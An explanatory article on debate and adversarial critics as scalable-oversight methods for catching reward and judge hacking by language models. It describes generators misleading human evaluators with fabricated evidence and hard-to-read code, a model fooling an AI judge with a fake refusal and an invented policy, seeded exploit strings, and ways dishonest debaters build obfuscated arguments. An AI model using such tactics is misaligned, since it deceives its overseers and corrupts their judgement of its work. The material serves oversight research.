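# Debate and adversarial checking: using an opponent model to catch answers that only look correct

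## How a generator comes to look correct without being correct

Debate and adversarial checking are methods for supervising AI models whose answers are difficult to verify. One model answers a question, a second argues against the answer, and a person or a third model decides whether to accept it. Developers improve these models, which today are mostly large language models, by scoring their answers and making the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Scorers make mistakes, so a model can also raise its score with wrong answers that look correct, and the second model is used to expose these.

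The *generator* is the model that produces the answer; papers on reinforcement learning usually call it the policy. The *judge* is the person or model that reads the answer and decides whether to accept it, and it is usually weaker than the generator. *Ground truth* is whether the answer is correct. Experimenters know this because they choose questions with known solutions, but the judge may not. The *reward* is the number the generator receives for an answer. In the cases relevant here, it comes from the judge's verdict, because establishing ground truth for every training example would cost too much or no one can do it.

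### What training and selection favour

In reinforcement learning, the generator typically writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. A run repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n answers and the system returns the one the judge scores highest, leaving the generator's parameters unchanged.

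When a judge scores the answers, neither reinforcement learning nor best-of-n selection checks them against ground truth. If some kind of wrong answer scores well, reinforcement learning makes it more common, and best-of-n selection picks it whenever it appears. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing the task better. When the errors are a judge's, this is called *judge hacking*. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

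The harm done by a judge's errors depends on the kind of error. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports best-of-32 selection with a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Single answers were correct 20.9% of the time, and selection by a perfect judge raised that to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the judge's verdicts lowered it to 53.1%. A judge that checked only the format of the answer gave 21.3%, about the same as no selection.

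When a generator fails a difficult question many times before one answer passes, that answer is more likely than usual to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) documents this pattern by having human experts re-examine accepted solutions. The generator produces few correct answers to such questions, so wrong answers that pass the check make up a larger share of those accepted.

### A hundred answers

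Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 62 accepted answers, 54 (87%) are correct, so a user who relies only on accepted answers does much better than the generator's 60%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Many papers call it the false positive rate.

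Once training has taught the generator which wrong answers pass, it still gets 60 answers right and 40 wrong, but the judge now accepts 36 of the 40 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 90%. Of the 90 answers the judge accepts, 54 are correct, which is 60%, the same share as before judging. The user can no longer use acceptance to tell which answers are more likely to be correct, because the judge passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.90, so a developer who watches only the reward would report a large improvement.

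The arithmetic is Bayes' rule in its odds form, which Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies to checkers of any kind. Let β be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and α the false acceptance rate. Then

odds of correctness after acceptance = odds before acceptance × β/α.

The odds before acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the first case, β/α is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 6.75, a probability of 87%. In the second case, β/α is 1, so the odds stay at 1.5, a probability of 60%.

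The judge is the same in both cases, but the wrong answers it receives are different. A false acceptance rate depends on both the judge and the generator, so a rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. The rate can rise in this way only if the judge's errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates random errors, which are unrelated to the answer's content, from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the answer such as its format or a keyword. A generator can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. If the judge had accepted a random fifth of all wrong answers, the generator could not have learned from those acceptances which wrong answers were more likely to pass.

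### Training that misled human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 preprint by Wen, Zhong and colleagues that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, gave an early demonstration with human judges. In standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect human ratings, fit a reward model that imitates them, and train the generator against that reward model. Earlier work on misleading models had mostly used prompts or rewards designed to make them mislead, but Wen and colleagues used ordinary rewards and observed the resulting behaviour.

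The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the generator picked one of two options and argued for it. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was correct, with the passage in front of them. In APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions.

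| Task and time limit | Reward during training | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, 3 minutes | Imitates verdicts of evaluators without time limits | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, 3 minutes | Imitates preferences of users of the Chatbot Arena website | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, 10 minutes | Passing the two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

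Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so their rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The trained generator's arguments for wrong options were more consistent and cited better-looking evidence, some of it fabricated. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on testing. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not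 explain their errors.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained on ground truth instead of the imitation reward. Correctness improved and false acceptances rose far less, so the problem came from the imitation reward. The generators were small by present standards, with seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the exact rates should not be assumed to hold for today's models or for experts with more time. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss, since developers use rewards like two of the three tested.

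### Training that misled stronger models

Most training now uses a model as the judge, and an obvious way to improve the judge is to have it reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta tested whether this helps. Their tasks were open-ended instructions without a checkable answer, so they used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a substitute for ground truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores. Non-reasoning judges gave the score directly, while reasoning judges first wrote out an analysis, which they had learned to do from the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained generators, each against one of these judges, for up to 1,200 steps, while the large model independently scored the generators' progress.

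With non-reasoning judges, most generators reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but the large model's score for the same outputs rose for a while and then fell. It fell very low with the smallest judges. By the end, every generator showed severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it. Question-specific scoring guidelines written by the large model did not prevent it either, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original generator.

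With reasoning judges, the two scores hardly diverged. Both rose towards the top of the scale, though the large model's score rose slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Anyone who treated the large model's score as ground truth would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

One trained generator, asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits that make a person successful, refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and a made-up policy that banned precisely this request. The large model gave this output a 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected by hand. They had already instructed the judge to penalise outputs crafted to win a high score, and further rewording the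 instructions to target this trick did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same eight-billion-parameter generator scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict any of this. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the large model slightly more closely than the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two judges produced entirely different generators. Hand inspection caught this hack because it was crude enough that a person would have recognized the refusal as a hack at once, unlike the arguments and programs in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

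### Which flaw the generator finds

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, but a generator does not exploit all of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) argues that training can reinforce a flaw in the generator's answers only if the generator sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The paper calls the product of those two rates the flaw's exposure, and predicts that the generator will learn the flaw with the highest exposure first.

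One set of experiments trained a generator on maths problems, using judges that compared its answers with a reference solution. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The generator hardly ever wrote such strings on its own, so the experimenters mixed 14 patterns into its earlier training at controlled rates. The generator learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first used the pattern it had seen most often in that earlier training. In only six of the 12 was this also the pattern the judge accepted most often. In two further runs, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the brace 69% of the time, but the generator initially wrote the brace more often. It exploited the brace first in both runs and had switched to "Thought process:" by step 300.

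Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group. The algorithm compares each answer with the group's average, so it reinforces fooling the judge most strongly on the problems the generator struggles most to solve.

Because the exploit was deliberately seeded, the experiment provides limited evidence of how often exploitation arises without seeding. Three comparison runs without it showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment does show how a more accurate judge can still be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy on a fixed test was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

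### Why a more careful judge is not enough

Careful judging does help. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it. But that judge had a reference solution to compare with, and the patterns were crude strings fixed in advance. In four other runs, the experimenters blocked one pattern by rule, and each time the generator exploited a different one.

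Even in principle, a judge's own verdicts cannot reveal all of its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose the judge gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but all the accepted answers are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The rewards and every update to the generator are then the same in both, so no monitor that uses only the training record can distinguish the worlds, however long the record. Nor can any adjustment based on that record guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because an update that suppresses the errors under one assignment of correctness suppresses correct answers under another. Distinguishing the worlds requires information about correctness from outside the judge's verdicts. Moya and colleagues obtain it through audits,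 in which someone establishes the ground truth for a sample of accepted answers.

Asking the judge again is a poor check on its verdict. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that an answer that has fooled a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too.

An opponent is another possible source of information for the judge. A critic that earns reward for exposing errors has a reason to search for the input on which a program crashes, or the sentence in the passage that contradicts a quotation. The judge then only has to run the program on that input or read that sentence, rather than assess the whole answer. In the hundred-answer example, the critic could earn reward by exposing any of the 36 wrong answers that now pass. A critic that trains alongside the generator can also learn to find new flaws as the generator changes, which a fixed list of known tricks cannot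 do. Debate turns this contest into a game with rules. The benefit depends on the judge being able to tell a real flaw from an invented one. If it cannot, the critic will also learn to exploit the judge and will persuade it to reject some correct answers.

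## The debate game: an opponent rewarded for exposing the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through *debate*, a game in which two models argue about an answer before a judge and one gains what the other loses. In the original rules, both models see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which model won. The judge's instruction could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

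In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving describes debate as a variant of an earlier scheme by Christiano, which broke hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. In debate, the objections break the question down, each narrowing the dispute to a smaller claim until the judge can decide the claim directly.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a model does best by answering honestly, because its opponent would expose a false answer.

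### One round, step by step

In many recent experiments, one model is the generator and the other is a *critic* that argues against the generator's answer. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The generator counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Some numbers appear in both lists, so it subtracts them once. It identifies these as the four multiples of 24 and answers 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.

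The critic objects that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but is not a multiple of 24. In versions of the game with a *rebuttal*, the generator can reply, though it can't truthfully refute this objection. The judge then reads the exchange and scores the answer.

To assess the whole solution, the judge would have to know why the overlap matters, recount three lists and notice that one of them is the wrong list. To assess the objection, it only has to divide 12 by 4 and by 6. A judge that would have passed the solution can still see that the objection is right. (The overlap consists of the eight multiples of 12, so the correct answer is 33.)

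However, the objection shows only that a step is wrong, and a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this matters when the judge must rule on the final answer, as in their experiments. After accepting the objection, the judge may still need to work out the correct answer itself, which is much harder than confirming one error.

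The generator's reward is the judge's score r, between 0 and 1, and the critic's is 1 − r. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues take eight independent votes from a judge model and set r to the share of votes for accepting the answer. If six votes are for accepting, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards add up to 1, one model's reward can rise only if the other's falls.

Write J(a, c) for the judge's score of answer a after critique c. The critic earns most by choosing the critique that makes J as small as possible. A generator that faces such a critic should therefore choose the answer that holds up best under its most damaging critique:

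best answer = the a that maximises [ the minimum over c of J(a, c) ].

Suppose that without a critic, the judge gives the solution that ends in 37 a score of 0.9 and a clumsier solution that ends in 33 a score of 0.8. Training on those scores favours 37, which is wrong. If the most damaging critique lowers the first score to 0.1 and the second only to 0.6, training with the critic favours 33. But if an invented flaw could lower the correct solution's score to 0.05, training would favour 37 again.

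The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, a developer can use the generator's answers without running the rest of the game.

### Versions of the game

Irving and colleagues let each debater choose what to argue for, so that neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, with one debater arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. This guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to count how often the correct answer wins, but it cannot show which answer a model would have chosen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added *open debate* in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. One debater defends the answer it would itself have given, and the other takes the opposite side.

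The generator-and-critic form mixes the two. The generator chooses its answer freely, but the critic earns reward only by arguing against it. When the answer is correct, the critic can gain only by raising trivial or false objections.

A rebuttal is meant to protect correct answers from false objections. If the generator had answered 33 and the critic had falsely claimed that the overlap consists of the multiples of 24, the generator could have replied that 12 is in the overlap but is not a multiple of 24. The evidence that extra turns help is mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts, and that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues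 saw a benefit from rebuttals in training, but only after they had weakened the judge.

Whoever speaks last can make a claim that nobody answers. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The debaters can write their statements simultaneously.
- They can play the game twice with the order reversed.
- The judge can give the disadvantaged side a few points, as players do in Go.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between simultaneous and alternating turns. But their debaters were following instructions and had not been trained in the game, so they had no chance to learn that a false claim is safest in the final turn.

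Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model, the consultant, defends an answer. The judge may question the consultant but hears no opposing case. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This represents a bad case of training on human ratings, in which right answers are rated no higher than wrong ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call it a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A debate that beats consultancy may still be no better than letting the judge answer the question alone, so they also tested the judge alone. They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen.

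### What a limited judge can decide with help

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that never makes a mistake but must finish in *polynomial time*, so its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

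Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P, such as whether a number is prime. If one model may send it a message, it can also check problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to verify. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a finished one. One model can therefore prove that a timetable exists by writing it out. When none exists, there may be no short message that proves this.

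An opponent can do the searching that the judge cannot. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the judge can compare any two destinations but cannot survey them all. The generator names a place, and the critic wins if it can name a better one. The generator can then win only by naming the best destination, although the judge makes just one comparison. In logical terms, the judge has settled whether there is an x such that, for every y, x is at least as good as y. This is the max–min formula with scores limited to 0 and 1.

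| What the judge receives | Question it can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) | P |
| One message x | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true? | NP |
| A message x and an objection y | Is there an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y? | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating messages | The same pattern, repeated | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in board games of limited length and counting the members of exponentially large sets. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Debate can handle PSPACE problems because, by a standard theorem, each can be written as "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a condition that is quick to check. One debater chooses the "there is"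 values, the other chooses the "for every" values, and the judge checks the condition at the end.

### Why the judge follows only one branch

A complete justification of an answer branches like a tree, because each point has several possible replies and each reply has several more. A debate follows a single path through the tree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by continuing the vacation debate, in which one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't have to list everything else that bears on the choice. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because by switching it concedes that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also loses if the opponent refutes just one of its points. In competitive debate between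 humans, by contrast, a debater can lose by leaving an argument unanswered.

Counting primes shows why one path can be enough. There are six primes between 0 and 15, but suppose the generator claims seven. It must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. The generator says four for 0 to 7, which is true, and three for 8 to 15, which is false. Because the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, however the generator divides the seven. The critic challenges 8 to 15, and the generator splits that range into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The critic challenges 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, and finally the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests that single number and rejects the answer.

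If the generator had truthfully claimed six and kept counting correctly, every challenge would have ended in a true claim, and the critic could not have won. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute over a billion numbers takes about 30 splits and one primality test. The judge can ignore the ranges the critic left unchallenged, provided the critic knew which range had the false count.

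The same idea works when the generator writes out its whole calculation at once. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse *cross-examination*, in which the critic points to one step and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The critic uses log₂ s bits to identify the operation, and the other three bits are its claimed output and two inputs. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem that debate can decide efficiently has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

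Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies, since no real model can solve everything in PSPACE. They also note that the splitting procedure does not handle simulations with random events. A dishonest generator could choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and checking one step would reveal nothing wrong.

### The 2018 image experiment

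Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels and kept fixed during the game. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six in total, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

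| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change its claim | Honest debater wins, claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When claims were fixed, the liar played a separate game on each image for each of the nine false digits, and won the image if it won any of those games. Fixing the claim still helped the honest debater a lot, because it could choose pixels that ruled out just the digit claimed in that game. When the liar could change its claim, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so the honest debater had to rule out all nine with the same few pixels. The honest debater also did better when it moved second. With four pixels and changeable claims, it won 68.4% of games moving second but only 51.0% moving first, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

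The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is an empty spot where the 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not reveal it.

The experiment tests how the game turns out when both sides play well, not whether training produces good play. Each debater chose its pixels with a search program rather than a trained model. The program tried 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge itself to evaluate how they would end. The evidence was also unusually trustworthy, because debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, though they could choose a misleading one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier that same year.

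Irving and colleagues also built a version for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in words before a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel per game, but can describe any number of them, because an opponent who knows that a description is false can win by revealing that pixel. An opponent who leaves it hidden effectively admits that the description is true. In informal games, players who knew the rules well found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment.

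### What the argument assumes

The judge has to be right about the small claim on which the debate ends. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worry that no objection may change the mind of a judge who already believes a false answer. The final claim may also contain terms the judge does not understand. In their example, two debaters reduce a dispute about a very long proof to one inference about "free functors", which a judge without the relevant mathematics has to check by its logical form alone. Some questions may not reduce to a small claim, because the answer depends on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together.

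The critic also has to be able to find the flaw. In code and logic tasks where the debaters and the judge saw the same material, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. Using the same model for both debaters keeps them about equally strong, but that may not be enough if finding an error is much harder than hiding one. In an *obfuscated argument*, a false claim rests on so many steps that neither side can feasibly locate the wrong one. The critic in the prime-counting game would fail against such an argument, because it has to know at every split which half is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules to address this.

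Finally, training has to bring both models close to the game's *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. The complexity results describe perfect play, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid argument about play that is only close to perfect. No theory guarantees that training will get that close, either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then start lying again. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching generators and critics from different stages of the same training run. They saw no clear sign of them, though both models seemed to stop improving well before the run ended.

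### Models that discuss a problem together

Many papers use "multi-agent debate" for a different method, in which several models solve a problem cooperatively. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the standard procedure. Several copies of a model each answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. No copy is rewarded for exposing an error, there is no weaker judge to convince, and the procedure involves no training. The copies usually converged on a single answer and expressed confidence in it even when it was wrong.

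A fair test has to account for the extra answers this procedure generates. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared it with *majority voting*, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time.

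| Responses generated | Cooperative discussion | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The additional round of discussion gained nothing, whereas three additional votes gained almost three points.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model of discussion, a copy's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value after the next round equals its present value. A single discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average, and nearly all the benefit comes from the vote. The result needs a symmetry condition, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes as requiring each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it listens to. The same paper cites a rival 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues,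 which proves that discussion can beat the initial vote under other conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) identifies one such condition. The expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round if the copies give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often correct.

Later experiments have found gains for some models, but not reliably. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion persistently beat voting with Qwen3-4B-Instruct but hardly at all with the older Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion has only a slight average advantage over voting, with many wins and losses that largely cancel out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested a model that reasons at length before answering, on a harder version of GSM8K. Accuracy was 73.0% without communication, 72.0% after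 discussion, and 73.6% when each copy reviewed its own work alone. These differences may be due to chance, but discussion used 12.3 times as many tokens as a single answer.

Pressure to agree is one reason for the weak results. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models almost always kept a correct answer when the majority shared it, but that a wrong majority made them less able to correct themselves. The critic in the adversarial game has the opposite incentive, because it loses reward whenever its agreement leads the judge to accept an answer.

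## Arguments too large to check, and the debate rules designed against them

The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a false step. Real debaters cannot always find one, which makes obfuscated arguments possible.

In their 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that people can write arguments too large to check. Researchers have since designed several sets of debate rules to counter these arguments.

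### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and human judges on physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers needed judges who were attentive but weaker at physics than the debaters, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

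Debaters arguing for wrong answers used several tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. Some debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under the new rules, each side had to list its claims, the opponent could object to them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. Other debaters made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later, once they knew which meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answer. In the human version, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

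None of these rules stopped a dishonest debater from writing a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In the physics examples, a reader who started from the conclusion could not tell at any of the early splits which half contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require examining every step. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They gave worked examples but no success rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

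### How to hide one false step

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing a factor. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has factors picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. An honest critic that could reliably say which one could repeat the process on narrower ranges until it found a factor, which nobody can do quickly.

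The researchers doubt that this example would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it, so a failure to find a factor proves little. Other obfuscated arguments have no weakness that is so easy to explain, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct them. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is strong enough to support the answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and repeats the procedure on both parts.

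A version in formal logic shows why this works. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be any statement that has a 50% chance of being true. The debater makes two claims:

- A
- if A, then F

The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is false. A critic that cannot tell whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can then defend "A" with a new statement, B, by claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". It can defend "if A, then F" the same way with another new statement, C. Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A critic that challenges claims at random will find it about once in a thousand debates.

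The judge cannot simply reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments often look the same. In an honest argument about one of the physics questions, the debaters had listed about 30 points before they were halfway through. The probabilities they gave to the claims at its end points never differed by more than about 4 percentage points, as when one side gave a claim nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

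A dishonest critic can therefore say of a true argument, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where," which is what an honest critic has to say of an obfuscated one. If the judge believes such objections, true arguments lose, and if the judge ignores them, false arguments win. The honest side could try to show that a capable critic would have found the mistake if there were one. But it may believe this because of an intuition gained from solving many similar problems, which it can't convey to the judge in a debate.

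Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate is trustworthy only when a critic that checks steps at random would have a reasonable chance of finding a false one. This holds if the argument is small enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Researchers have since developed rules for both cases.

### Doubly-efficient debate: write out every step

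*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) deals with arguments small enough to search. It considers a procedure of T steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The theory treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. The debaters use their own predictions of what people would answer, while the judge asks actual people, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

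In the simplest version, the judge checks only the step that the critic names, as in the game where the generator writes out its whole calculation. If that step involves human judgement, the judge asks a person.

The honest side always wins this game, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the generator has carried out the procedure correctly, the critic has no false step to name. If the generator's final answer is wrong, at least one step is false, and the critic finds it by carrying out the procedure itself. Each debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, little more than the procedure takes. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is, and its other work grows only with the logarithm of T. "Doubly efficient" means that the work stays small for both the honest debater and the judge.

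In this setup, an obfuscated argument gives the generator no advantage, because it has to write out every step and a critic with similar computing power can check them all. For example, to prove by search that RSA-2048 has no factors, the generator would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

The game also works when nobody specifies the procedure in advance, because the generator can propose its own plan, write a justification and defend both. The protocol therefore covers any problem whose solution people could verify, given enough time, by reading a written argument of manageable length. Once the models are trained, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the game without human judges and accept the generator's output unless the critic objects.

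### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this with an oracle that returns "yes" with some probability, as if it asked a randomly chosen person each time. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The generator has to leave out studies with clear flaws, and for each study it states how likely a person is to see such a flaw. Suppose it states three quarters for one study and the critic disputes this. The judge then asks a sample of people, and the generator wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

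If the critic doesn't object, the procedure needs a definite answer to continue, so the debaters draw one at random with the stated probability. To prevent either side from controlling the draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, produced by a copy that has not seen the other side's number. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as at least one side chose its number honestly.

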